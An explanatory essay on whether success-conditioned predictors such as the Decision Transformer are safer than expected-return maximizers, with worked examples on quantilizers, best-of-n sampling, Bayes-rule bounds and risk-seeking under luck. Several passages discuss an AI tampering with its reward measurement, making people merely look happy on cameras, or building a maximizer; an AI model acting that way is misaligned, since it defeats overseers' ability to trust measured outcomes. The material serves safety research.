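# Whether success-conditioned predictors are safer or more reckless than expected-return maximizers

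## Acting by prediction and acting by maximization

A success-conditioned predictor is a predictive model that people use to choose actions. They describe a situation to the model, add that things turned out well, and carry out the action it predicts. An expected-return maximizer instead takes the available action that would bring the highest reward on average. Maximization is the standard aim of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that builds systems to act and collect rewards. Acting by prediction is newer and needs little more than the training methods that produce language models.

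Researchers disagree about which design is safer. A predictor's answers stay close to its training data, so it might pursue a goal only mildly and avoid strange ways of reaching it. But good outcomes sometimes follow bad decisions, and a model that predicts what came before a good outcome will predict some of those decisions too.

### Policies, returns and priors

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent as a system that receives observations from an environment and responds with actions. Its *policy* is the rule that turns the observations so far into the next action. A policy may be random, for example giving one action a probability of 70% and another 30%. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game of chess. The *return* is the total reward measured over one episode, and the measured reward may not reflect what the designers wanted.

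Returns vary between episodes even under a fixed policy, because dice rolls and opponents' replies differ. The expected return is the average over that variation. An expected-return maximizer takes the action a with the highest E[R | a], the average return R given that action, regardless of how often anyone has taken it before.

A predictive model, by contrast, starts from what usually happens. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that infers the likely state of the world from some observations and uses it to predict further observations. The *prior* is the distribution over behaviour that the model predicts before it is given the outcome. *Conditioning* means supplying a further fact and reading off the changed prediction. On this view, prompting a language model is a form of conditioning, because the prompt fixes some of the words and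 the model predicts the rest.

The further fact may lie in the future. If we learn that we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, as Hubinger and colleagues put it, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. In the same way, the news that an episode ended well changes the prediction about the action that came before. Call the good ending the *success event*, S, and write P(S) for its probability under the prior. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action after conditioning:

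P(a | S) = P(a) × P(S | a) / P(S)

Here P(a) is the prior probability of the action, and P(S | a) is the probability of success if the agent takes it. A success-conditioned predictor samples its action from this distribution. It therefore often chooses common actions that succeed fairly often, and a rare action becomes likely only if its success rate is much higher than that of the alternatives.

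The formula does not define success. One common choice is a *return threshold*, under which S occurs if the return is at least some number t. The calculation then uses only an action's chance of reaching t, not its average return. Another choice is a *proportional success label*. The operator rescales returns to run from 0 to 1 and labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return, so an episode with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labeled a success. P(S | a) is then the action's rescaled expected return, which is what the maximizer maximizes, but the predictor still multiplies it by the prior.

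### From predictor to actor

Engineers build a success-conditioned predictor from records of past behaviour. They label each episode with its outcome and train a model to predict the actions from the situation and the outcome. At run time, they enter a good outcome in place of a recorded one, and the system carries out the predicted action.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, presented this as a reversal of the usual method. Standard systems learn to predict rewards, whereas his takes desired rewards as input, in commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". To create training examples, one takes any two moments in past experience, adds up the reward collected between them, and trains the network to respond to a command for exactly that reward in exactly that time with the action the agent took at the earlier moment. Even accidental behaviour is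 therefore a correct example of obeying some command. A run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples. The operator can then command more reward than any past run achieved, relying on the network to generalize.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The model reads an episode as a sequence in which each step has three parts: the reward still to come, the state of the environment and the action. The operator sets a target return at the start, and after each action the program subtracts the reward just received from the target. In one test the agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeeded 3.1% of the time, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of its attempts. Conservative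 Q-learning, a method that estimates expected returns and deliberately keeps the estimates low, succeeded in 13.3%. Imitating only the successful episodes reached 95.1%, so in this task nearly all of the improvement over random actions seems to come from selecting those episodes.

Chen and colleagues conjectured that their model, the Decision Transformer, needed no added caution because it does not search for the action with the highest estimated value. Such a search tends to find actions whose estimates are wrong, so a model that doesn't run one is less likely to exploit errors. However, the Decision Transformer only approximates exact conditioning. On the Atari game Seaquest, it could respond to target returns higher than any in its data, where conditioning by Bayes' rule is undefined.

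The same method works on text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored each segment of a small language model's training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When they generated text after the "good" marker, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used five quality labels, from low to high, on models with 7.5 billion parameters. Training from scratch with the labels raised the average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. In a related experiment, models trained with labels did about as well as ordinary ones when the prompt had no label, which suggests that the improvement came from asking for high quality in the prompt.

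Many developers skip the label and instead let a model make many attempts, discard the failures and train the model further on the successes. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats this practice and the Decision Transformer as versions of one procedure, in which a system learns to act the way it did when it eventually succeeded. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, list robot control and the later training stages of large language models among the procedure's current uses.

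### The hope of mild optimization

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) uses an analogy with image models to argue that success-conditioned predictors are safer than maximizers. Searching for the image that a classifier rates most strongly as "cat" produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, but an image generator given the caption "cat" produces an ordinary cat, because it makes images like those in its training data. Marks expected agents to show the same contrast. A model that has learned from people playing the game Breakout, conditioned on a high score, should play like a person who scores high. If the people in the training records never knock over vases while they work or cheat to raise their score, the model is unlikely to do so either, even when the objective leaves vases out.

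How widely the argument applies depends on how the operator conditions the system. Conditioning on an adequate score demands little of the system. Conditioning on the top few per cent of past scores makes it resemble a quantilizer, a system that samples from the best fraction of a trusted prior. Marks was more nervous about weighting each course of action by the exponential of its reward, because an action with a very high reward then becomes likely even if it is rare in the data. The post presents all this as a sketch that needs experiments, and it concedes that harmful behaviour may lie quite close to desirable behaviour. It also acknowledges that systems that imitate people will not do much better than the best people, a limit that Marks proposed to lift by retraining the model on its own episodes.

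Hubinger and colleagues made a stronger claim about language models, calling careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of them. They meant using the models to predict useful things, such as the results of a long research project, and did not extend the claim to a predictor that plans directly in the world.

A language model writes its whole answer, so when an operator asks for a good one, the quality depends mostly on the model's own output. Conditioning on success also preserves a variety of good answers, which is useful in itself. An agent acting in the world controls only its actions, and the rest of the outcome depends on markets, weather and other people. It also gains less from a varied set of plans, because it will carry out just one.

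Russo proved that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate of the policy it starts from, and that when it improves that rate little, it has hardly changed the policy. The guarantee covers success as the operator defines it. If success means reaching a return threshold, a policy can succeed more often and still have a lower average return.

### The worry about luck

*Luck* is the part of an outcome that depends on chance or hidden facts rather than on the agent's choice. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) argues that conditioning on a high return cannot separate luck from good judgement. Selecting the episodes that ended well removes those in which the same actions ended badly, so gambles appear always to succeed. The paper describes a small game in which the conditioned agent sometimes gambles, however much data it has, even though a safe action guarantees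 the return that the operator requests. It also points out that the usual benchmarks, simulated locomotion and Atari games, involve little or no chance. The Decision Transformer's good results there are therefore weak evidence about how it would behave in riskier settings.

Korbak raised a related objection to the method with exponential weights in a comment on Marks's post. The method favours good moves by the environment as well as by the agent. The agent in effect assumes that the best next state will always follow, however improbable, which Korbak called an "optimism bias".

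The conditioned answer is valid as a prediction. If a gambler came home rich, the dice probably did fall well. Using that prediction as a plan is a mistake because, as Russo observes, a policy can imitate the actions from successful episodes but cannot re-create the luck. Schmidhuber had already recognized this problem in 2019, and for random environments he suggested commands that specify an expected reward instead of an actual one.

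### Three options

A small invented example allows a direct comparison of the two arguments. An agent chooses once among three options. The prior is how often each option appears in the model's unconditioned predictions.

| Option | Prior | Measured return | Average measured return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady | 80% | 10 for certain | 10 |
| B, gamble | 19% | 40 with probability 0.1, otherwise −10 | −5 |
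| C, tampering | 1% | 100 for certain | 100 |

The average return for B is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (−10) = −5. Option C interferes with the measurement, so the recorded return is 100 while the real result is a disaster. This can happen because the measured return is a *proxy*, a stand-in for what people want.

A maximizer of measured return always picks C, and would do so even if the prior for C were one in a million, because the prior does not enter its calculation. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same failure in a planner that always picks the action predicted to lead to the most happy humans. Such a planner could easily choose a world in which people merely look happy on the cameras. If C is unavailable, the maximizer always picks A, because it weights B's possible 40 by only one tenth and the likely loss by nine tenths. All this assumes that the maximizer has the averages right.

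The success-conditioned predictor has no fixed choice, because its odds of picking each option depend on the success event. If the operator asks for a return of at least 10, option A always qualifies. It was by far the most common option to begin with, so it remains by far the most likely, and C remains rare. If the operator instead asks for at least 40, option A can never qualify, so the higher target rules out the only option that is good for anybody and leaves only the gamble and the tampering.

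Which design is safer therefore depends on what can go wrong. If the measurement is sound and the danger is bad luck, the maximizer avoids B because it compares average returns, while a predictor with a high threshold may choose B. If the danger is an unusual action that makes the measured return falsely high, the predictor at least starts with a low probability of taking that action, while the maximizer chooses it because of the high return.

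## How the prior limits what conditioning can do

In the three-option example, a target of 10 kept tampering rare, while a target of 40 left only the gamble and the tampering. One short calculation covers both cases. Let B be any event we want to avoid, such as the agent interfering with the measurement. (B stands for a bad event here, not for the gamble in the table.) B and success cannot occur together more often than B occurs at all, so

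P(B | S) = P(B and S) / P(S) ≤ P(B) / P(S)

Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of a bad event by at most 1/P(S), where P(S) is the prior probability of success. If half of all episodes succeed under the prior, no event can become more than twice as likely. An event with prior probability zero stays impossible. The bound holds for every event, including dangers the designers never thought of.

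If success means a return of at least 10, the steady option and the tampering always succeed and the gamble succeeds one time in ten:

P(S) = 0.80 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.829

The probability of tampering rises from 1% to 0.01/0.829, or 1.2%, while the steady option rises to 96.5% and the gamble falls from 19% to 2.3%. With a target of 40, P(S) is 0.029, so the bound is about 34 times the prior and tampering rises to 34%. Tampering reaches the bound exactly in both cases because it always counts as a success. The bound is tight for any behaviour that reliably produces a high measured return, which includes most tampering worth worrying about, and is loose for behaviour that often fails.

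The bound also holds when an agent acts on the prediction. Given a return of at least 10, the model predicts that any gamble paid off. An agent that acts on this prediction gambles 2.3% of the time but loses nine in ten of those gambles, so it takes the loss about 2.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% under the prior. The bound holds because conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/P(S). Each action has the same consequences as before, so the real probability of any consequence rises by at most the same factor. This argument covers a single decision; an agent that conditions again after every step can exceed the bound.

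The success probability, P(S), also determines how far conditioning moves the whole prediction. KL divergence measures the distance between two distributions as the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Conditioning removes the failed episodes and divides the probability of each successful one by P(S), so every remaining episode has a log ratio of −ln P(S), and the divergence is −ln P(S) too. This is 0.19 for a target of 10 and 3.5 for a target of 40. Part of the divergence comes from luck rather than behaviour, and for the choice of action alone it is 0.13 with a target of 10.

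### Quantilizers

A quantilizer has the same kind of ceiling by design. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a replacement for maximizers whose objectives leave something out. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

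The designer supplies a prior over actions, such as a model of what a person would do, and a score for each action, usually its expected utility. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and samples from the best fraction q, keeping the relative odds those actions had under the prior. It imitates the prior at q = 1 and becomes a maximizer over the actions the prior allows as q approaches zero. In the running example, with measured average return as the score, a 0.1-quantilizer tampers 10% of the time and takes the steady option the other 90%.

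Taylor's main theorem bounds the expected harm that the score omits, assuming that no action's hidden harm is negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/q, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the prior. Sampling from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the prior's expected hidden harm, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times.

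No other design has a better guarantee of this kind. If another design multiplied the probability of one action by more than 1/q, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the design would exceed the limit. Among designs that never multiply an action's probability by more than 1/q, quantilization gets the highest score, because it raises the best actions by the full factor until no probability is left to assign. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, adds that a maximizer with a penalty for unusual actions lacks this protection. It still tends to settle on one action, and if that action is very rare under the prior, the harm can be enormous.

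Taylor's cost guarantee carries over to a success-conditioned predictor, with P(S) in place of q, but the predictor and the quantilizer still rank actions differently. A quantilizer with q = 0.029 tampers 34% of the time, as does the predictor with a target of 40. Because the quantilizer ranks actions by average return, it takes the steady option the other 66% of the time, whereas the predictor takes the gamble. The ceiling limits how much probability any one action can gain, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining probability goes to sensible actions.

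### What the guarantee assumes

Limiting harm to a multiple of the prior's harm is reassuring only if the prior's harm is low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the prior to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but hard optimization might choose only from bad apples. The paper also notes that nobody has explained where a trusted prior would come from, and that q is dangerous to tune. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

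In the running example, the average measured return is 19 at q = 0.1, and the quantilizer tampers 10% of the time. At q = 0.02 the average is 55 and the quantilizer tampers half the time. At q = 0.01 the average is 100 and it always tampers. An operator who watched only the measured return would see steady improvement as q fell.

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) restates the assumption in terms of errors in the score. Suppose that, on average, the score does not overstate the true value of actions drawn from the prior by much. An action with a prior probability of one in a million could still have a score a million points too high, since it would add only one point to the average error. A maximizer may well pick that action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 loses at most 100 times the average overstatement. If the errors are as unfavourable as this assumption allows, the best response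 is to quantilize, or to do nothing if quantilizing cannot guarantee a positive result.

The theorem also depends on hidden effects being costs. Carey divides the value of an action into the designers' score and a hidden remainder, and compares strategies by the result that each can guarantee:

| Hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses only, small on average under the prior | Quantilizing (in some cases imitation, which is q = 1) |
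| Losses no larger than a fixed amount, gains of any size | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the amounts |
| Losses and gains of any size | Imitating the prior |

As an example of the last row, suppose that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half have a hidden cost of a million. Imitating the prior would have an average effect of zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the harmful half because those actions have slightly better scores, and it would then lose a million on average. MIRI lists this among the design's known weaknesses, along with poor behaviour in repeated games. Carey thought this was the right model for a fully general autonomous agent, since ordinary actions can have very large effects much later. The theorem might apply to narrower tasks if a small improvement on human performance is enough and the score and the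 human examples together include everything important. Carey considered it an open question whether any important task meets these conditions.

Very harmful actions are a problem even when they are rare. An action with a prior probability of one in a billion and a harm of a trillion units adds 1,000 units to the prior's average harm, and no realistic number of test samples would reveal it. Trusting a prior therefore requires some understanding of how it arose, not just a long record of harmless samples.

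A quantilizer might also build a maximizer. People raised this objection to earlier proposals for agents that settle for "good enough", because building a maximizer is one way to get a good-enough result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the prior. *Embedded Agency* raises the concern that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or creates new agents. Both points can be true. If B is the event of building a maximizer, the quantilizer's probability of B is at most P(B)/q, as for any other event, so the protection depends on P(B) being small. It might not be very small in a prior drawn from the work of software engineers, who write optimizers as part of their job.

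### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization* (2024), a short reference entry, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Commenters on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* disagree. One suggests taking a language model thought to be safe, estimating from samples what score marks the top few per cent, and then sampling until an answer exceeds that score. Another expects such a system to be easy to build but too weak to be of much use. The method needs only a model and an automatic scorer, both of which are common, so the practical obstacle seems to be finding a prior that can be trusted.

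According to the first commenter, best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. It draws n answers from the prior and keeps the one with the highest score. A bad answer can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its prior probability, compared with 1/q times for the quantilizer. In the running example, best-of-10 tampers 9.6% of the time, against 10% for the 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-n is slightly milder because it has no sharp cutoff. About 35% of the time, none of the ten draws falls in the top tenth of the prior, and the system returns a more ordinary answer.

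Researchers have often given the KL divergence of best-of-n from its prior as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10 this is 1.40, compared with 2.30 for sampling from the top tenth. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the good answer approaches 1 and the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to repeat one, as with long passages of text.

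Beirami and colleagues also showed that the chosen answer beats a single draw from the prior at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91% for ten draws and 99% for a hundred. Going from ten to a hundred adds at most about eight points to the win rate, but it raises the ceiling on the probability of a bad answer tenfold. Win rate doesn't measure how much better the chosen answer is, so the extra draws may still be worthwhile on hard problems. For everyday tasks, though, most of the benefit comes from the early draws, while the worst-case risk keeps growing in proportion to n.

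### Conditioning as cautious improvement

The ceiling limits how far conditioning can move a policy, and Russo worked out how far it does move. Let V be the chance of success in a given situation before the agent chooses an action, and Q(a) the chance of success if it chooses action a and then follows the prior. Conditioning on success multiplies the prior probability of a by Q(a)/V, so an action that succeeds twice as often as the average becomes twice as likely.

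Russo proved that this simple rule solves an optimization problem of a familiar type. *Trust-region* methods in reinforcement learning look for the best improvement to a policy within a fixed distance of the current one, because estimates of what works become unreliable further away. Success conditioning does the same without anyone intending it. In a task with one decision, it has the highest success rate of any policy within a certain distance of the prior. With several decisions, it maximizes a standard first-order estimate of the improvement. The measure of distance is chi-squared divergence:

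χ² = sum over actions of P(a) × (new probability of a / P(a) − 1)²

A quantity that Russo calls *action-influence* limits the distance. It is the variance of Q(a) over actions drawn from the prior, divided by V². Action-influence is high when the choice of action makes a large difference to success, and zero when every action works equally well.

The relative gain from the choice, the change in the policy as measured by χ², and the action-influence are all equal. Under the new policy, the average value of Q is the sum of P(a) × Q(a)²/V, which equals V + Var(Q)/V, where Var(Q) is the variance of Q over the prior. The gain relative to V is therefore Var(Q)/V², which is the action-influence. The formula for χ² gives the same value because the ratio of new to old probability is Q(a)/V. Russo showed that this equality holds separately in every situation the agent can reach. Because a variance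 cannot be negative, exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. Improvements in any later choices can only add to the gain.

For a target of at least 10 in the running example, all three quantities are 0.181. The success rate rises by 18.1% of its old value, from 82.9% to 97.9%. It doesn't reach 100% because the agent still gambles occasionally and usually loses when it does. If the operator uses a proportional success label instead of a threshold, the theorem guarantees that the average measured return won't fall.

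The improvement from conditioning can be tiny. Russo gives the example of a choice between two slot machine arms, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The prior picks each half the time. After conditioning on success, the agent picks the better arm with probability 0.505, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. With enough data, a maximizer would learn to pick the better arm every time and succeed at a rate of 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. The gain is small because success carries very little information about which arm the agent pulled. The ceiling would have allowed a much larger change, since P(S) is one half and the probability of picking the better arm could have doubled from 50% to 100%.

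Russo sees an advantage in this kind of failure, because an operator can detect it. The operator can estimate the improvement without running the new policy, by comparing it with the old one on successful episodes that already have labels. How well this check works in large-scale training is still unknown.

The choice of distance measure matters most for rare actions. Suppose an action has a prior probability of one in a million and a designer limits the total divergence to 1. Under KL divergence, the new policy may take the action up to about 9.5% of the time. Under chi-squared divergence, the maximum is about 0.1%. Russo showed that as an action's prior probability δ shrinks, its maximum probability under a fixed limit shrinks like √δ for chi-squared but only like 1/ln(1/δ) for KL. Many developers use a KL penalty to keep language models near their starting point during reinforcement learning,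 which allows large increases in rare behaviour much more readily than a chi-squared penalty would.

A trained network only approximates exact conditioning, so Russo also bounded the resulting error in the success rate. But a bound on the average error is weak protection against rare disasters. Suppose a text model gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the prior excludes. Its average prediction loss on successful examples rises by only about 0.01, which engineers could easily overlook, and Russo's bound keeps the success rate within about seven percentage points of the ideal. Yet the model produces the excluded answer once in a hundred attempts, when exact conditioning would never produce it.

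### When a rare action takes over

Russo calls success conditioning conservative, and in one sense it is, because the policy never changes by more than the relative improvement it obtains. But this limit depends on the success rates in the data and isn't set in advance, so it is very large when those rates differ enormously.

Consider an action that the prior takes once in a thousand times and that always succeeds. What happens to it depends on how often everything else succeeds:

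| Success rate of all other actions | P(S) | Probability of the rare action after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.05% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 91% |

In the bottom row, P(S) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0010999, so conditioning on success raises the rare action's probability from 0.001 to 0.001/0.0010999, or about 0.91. This is the ceiling, 909 times the prior. Russo's theorem still holds, with the success rate rising from 0.11% to 91% and a chi-squared divergence of 826. A designer who had capped the divergence at 1 would have kept the action's probability to about 3.3%. An expected-return maximizer with success as its reward would choose the action 100% of the time in every row, so it behaves very differently from the conditioned predictor in the top row and nearly the same in the bottom row.

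Whether this is good depends on the action. When ordinary attempts almost never solve the problem and one unusual method always does, we would like the system to use that method, unless it is tampering. A 91% chance of tampering is a disaster, and the prior of one in a thousand has given hardly any protection against it. The protection depends on how likely success by bad means is under the prior, compared with success by acceptable means, so a low prior probability for the bad action helps little if honest success is even less likely.

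### Power and danger

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) makes a similar but broader objection, concluding that quantilizing has little advantage over the underlying model because any gain in power comes with a loss of safety. Jermyn argues that the natural way to get a trusted prior is to train a model on human behaviour and ask it what a good person would do when attempting the task. A single sample from that model is about as safe and as capable as a good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the prior. Sampling many times and keeping the best answer makes the system more powerful by moving it into behaviour that the prior rarely produces, where there is less reason to trust it. Asking for an "extremely capable" person has a similar effect, since capable people can do more harm, and the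 model might also imitate something other than a person.

He added that the gain takes a lot of computing power. To find an answer in the top thousandth of the prior, a system needs about a thousand samples, which is as much selection as about ten yes-or-no choices provide. Developers might do better to use that computing power for a larger model. A predictor trained on success labels avoids most of this sampling because it produces the conditioned answer directly, but it has the same trade-off between power and safety.

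MIRI mentions targeted impact, Taylor's term for a possible way around the trade-off. The designer would specify a restricted domain in which the system must have little effect, and accept larger effects elsewhere. Jermyn could not see how the resulting procedure differed from ordinary quantilization, and asked readers to explain.

One reader replied under Jermyn's post that quantilizers were never supposed to be safer than the models they sample from, only safer than systems that don't start from such a model, and only when the prior is safe and the task doesn't require very strict selection. This seems right, within those limits. Both conditions hold in the top row of the table, where a maximizer takes the rare action every time and the predictor takes it one time in five hundred.

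Jermyn's trade-off is also a worst case. By Bayes' rule, the danger grows only to the extent that dangerous behaviour succeeds more often than average. Suppose that 1% of a model's plans are dangerous and that one ordinary plan in a thousand succeeds. If dangerous plans also succeed one time in a thousand, they remain 1% of the successes, however hard the task, but if they succeed one time in a hundred, they make up 9%. An operator who wants more power from a conditioned model therefore needs to find out how often plans drawn from the prior succeed at the task by acceptable means, and whether the measure of success favours dangerous plans.

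## How conditioning gives credit to luck

Within the ceiling on conditioning, luck often decides which actions gain probability. Removing tampering from the running example isolates the effect of luck. The remaining options are A, a steady option that always returns 10, and B, a gamble that returns 40 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The prior then gives A a probability of 80.8% and B 19.2%.

In 1,000 episodes under this prior, the agent would take the steady option 808 times and gamble 192 times, winning about 19 of the gambles. If the operator asks for a return of at least 40, only those 19 episodes meet the condition. The model therefore predicts that the agent gambled and won, which is correct for an episode that ended with a return of 40. But the agent controls only whether it gambles, not whether it wins. When it acts on the prediction, it gambles every time, still wins one time in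 ten, and averages a return of −5.

Bayes' rule shows where the two predictions come from. Write o for the outcome of chance, such as a winning gamble:

P(a, o | S) = P(a) × P(o | a) × P(S | a, o) / P(S)

The agent can change P(a), the probability of the action, but not P(o | a), the odds of the dice. Conditioning on success shifts the model's beliefs about both. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes the same feature in *control as inference*, a family of methods that treat choosing actions as a probability calculation. The calculation covers the agent's future observations as well as its actions.

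Overestimating a gamble's chance of winning does not always lead to a reckless choice. Suppose the operator asks for a return of at least 10. The successes are then the 808 steady episodes and the 19 winning gambles. The model still predicts that every gamble wins, because conditioning on success discards the 173 that lost. But discarding them also leaves few gambles among the successes, so the probability of gambling falls from 19.2% to 2.3%. An action's credit is P(S | a), its success rate over good and bad luck together. The gamble's success rate is 10% whether the target is 10 or 40, while the steady option's is 100% for a target of 10 and zero for a target of 40.

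### The definition of success decides

A success label is a rule that gives each return a chance of counting as a success. The table compares four such rules. Under the exponential rule, that chance is proportional to exp(0.1 × return), scaled so that a return of 40 always counts as a success.

| Success label | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Gamble after conditioning | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
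| None (the prior) | – | – | 19.2% | 7.1 |
| Return of at least 10 | 100% | 10% | 2.3% | 9.7 |
| Proportional to the return | 40% | 10% | 5.6% | 9.2 |
| Exponential in the return | 5.0% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 5.0 |
| Return of at least 40 | 0% | 10% | 100% | −5 |

Every row has the same prior, options and odds, yet the probability of gambling falls under two of the labels and rises under the other two. The proportional label rescales returns so that the worst (−10) becomes 0 and the best (40) becomes 1. The steady return of 10 therefore becomes 0.4, and the gamble's average of −5 becomes 0.1.

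Whether a risky option gets extra credit depends on the shape of the rule. A certain return of 10 and a coin toss between 0 and 20 have the same average, so a proportional label gives them equal credit. The exponential label curves upward, so the coin toss gains more from the 20 than it loses from the 0, and its credit is about 1.5 times that of the certain 10. A threshold can favour either option. With a target of 10, the certain option always succeeds and the coin toss succeeds half the time, while with a target of 20, only the coin toss can succeed.

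None of these labels is wrong in itself. Someone who will lose everything unless they repay a debt of 40 tomorrow may be right to gamble. The problem arises when the operator cares about the average return but asks for an exceptional one.

### Why exponential weights favour risk

Exponential weights are common in control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard construction. Each step of an episode counts as "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward, and the agent's actions are inferred given that every step was optimal. An episode's conditioned probability is then proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward.

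The method works well when the environment contains no chance. The episode with the highest reward becomes the most likely, and the others become exponentially less likely. When outcomes depend on chance, the method values an action by the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and one very good outcome can dominate that average even when disasters are much more likely. Levine calls these values optimistic and the behaviour risk-seeking. The agent plans as if it could alter the environment's odds a little, with a larger penalty for larger changes, and so remove the rare disasters that make an action risky.

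A dial, β, sets the strength of the weights, which become exp(β × return). The value of an option is then

(1/β) × ln E[exp(β × R)]

If the return R has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(βR) is exp(βm + β²v/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives a value of m + βv/2, so higher variance raises an option's value. At β = 0.1, an option with an average return of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 has a value of 0.05 × 400 = 20, twice that of a guaranteed return of 10.

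Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, call this dial a risk parameter. Near zero it gives the ordinary average return, and above zero it favours risk. The idea is older than control as inference. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, trace it to work on risk-sensitive control, where a parameter of the opposite sign makes the controller avoid risk. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, proved that the policy produced by exact conditioning is the limit of a series of risk-sensitive policies, on the risk-seeking side.

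The variance formula is exact for normal returns and roughly right for other returns when β is small. It can badly understate the value of a gamble with a rare, large win. Option B has a mean of −5 and a variance of 225, so at β = 0.1 the formula values it at 6.25, less than the steady 10. Its true value under exponential weights is 17.6, because the rare win gets nearly all of the weight.

The strength of the weights matters as much as their form. At β = 0.05, the probability of gambling is 15.6%, a little below the prior. It rises above the prior at a β of about 0.07 and reaches 90.6% at β = 0.2. An operator who raises β to improve performance may see an improvement at first, but then gambling may increase rapidly.

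### Timid and reckless targets

Paster and colleagues designed a gambling task with three actions. The training data came from an agent that picked each action a third of the time. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its losses must average −6. The other gamble averages −5.

Suppose the operator asks for a return of exactly 1. The safe action reaches it every time and the milder gamble half the time, so exact conditioning picks the safe action two thirds of the time and the milder gamble one third of the time. The average return is 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17. Conditioning drops the worst gamble and raises the average from −2.17, but it leaves the milder gamble as likely as it was in the data.

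Exact conditioning becomes reckless when only the worst gamble can reach the target. It then takes that gamble every time and averages −5, the lowest average any policy can have in this task. The random agent that produced the data averaged −2.17.

In the experiment, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target. Conservative Q-learning, the cautious value-based method, averaged 1.0, the highest possible score.

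*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives one example of reckless behavior and one of timid behavior. In the reckless example, one action returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always returns 10. Conditioning on a return of 100 selects the first action, although its average return is only 1. In the timid example, a good slot machine arm wins 90% of the time and a bad arm wins 10% of the time, but only 10% of the pulls in the data are of the good arm. The bad arm's lucky wins are therefore as common in the data as the good arm's wins, so an agent conditioned on winning picks each arm half the time. It wins 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the data and 90% for an expected-return maximizer.

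A driving test shows both failures in one system. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated car that follows another along a straight road. The leading car is equally likely to brake hard at the last moment or speed away, and the follower cannot tell in advance which it will do. The follower earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 points for a crash.

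| Driver | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Imitation of all the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best recorded driver as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the car crashed every time the leader braked and did much worse than plain imitation. With the lower target, it never crashed, but it held back even when the road was clear. An intermediate target worked better, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value arbitrary and expected it to be hard to choose without testing in the real setting.

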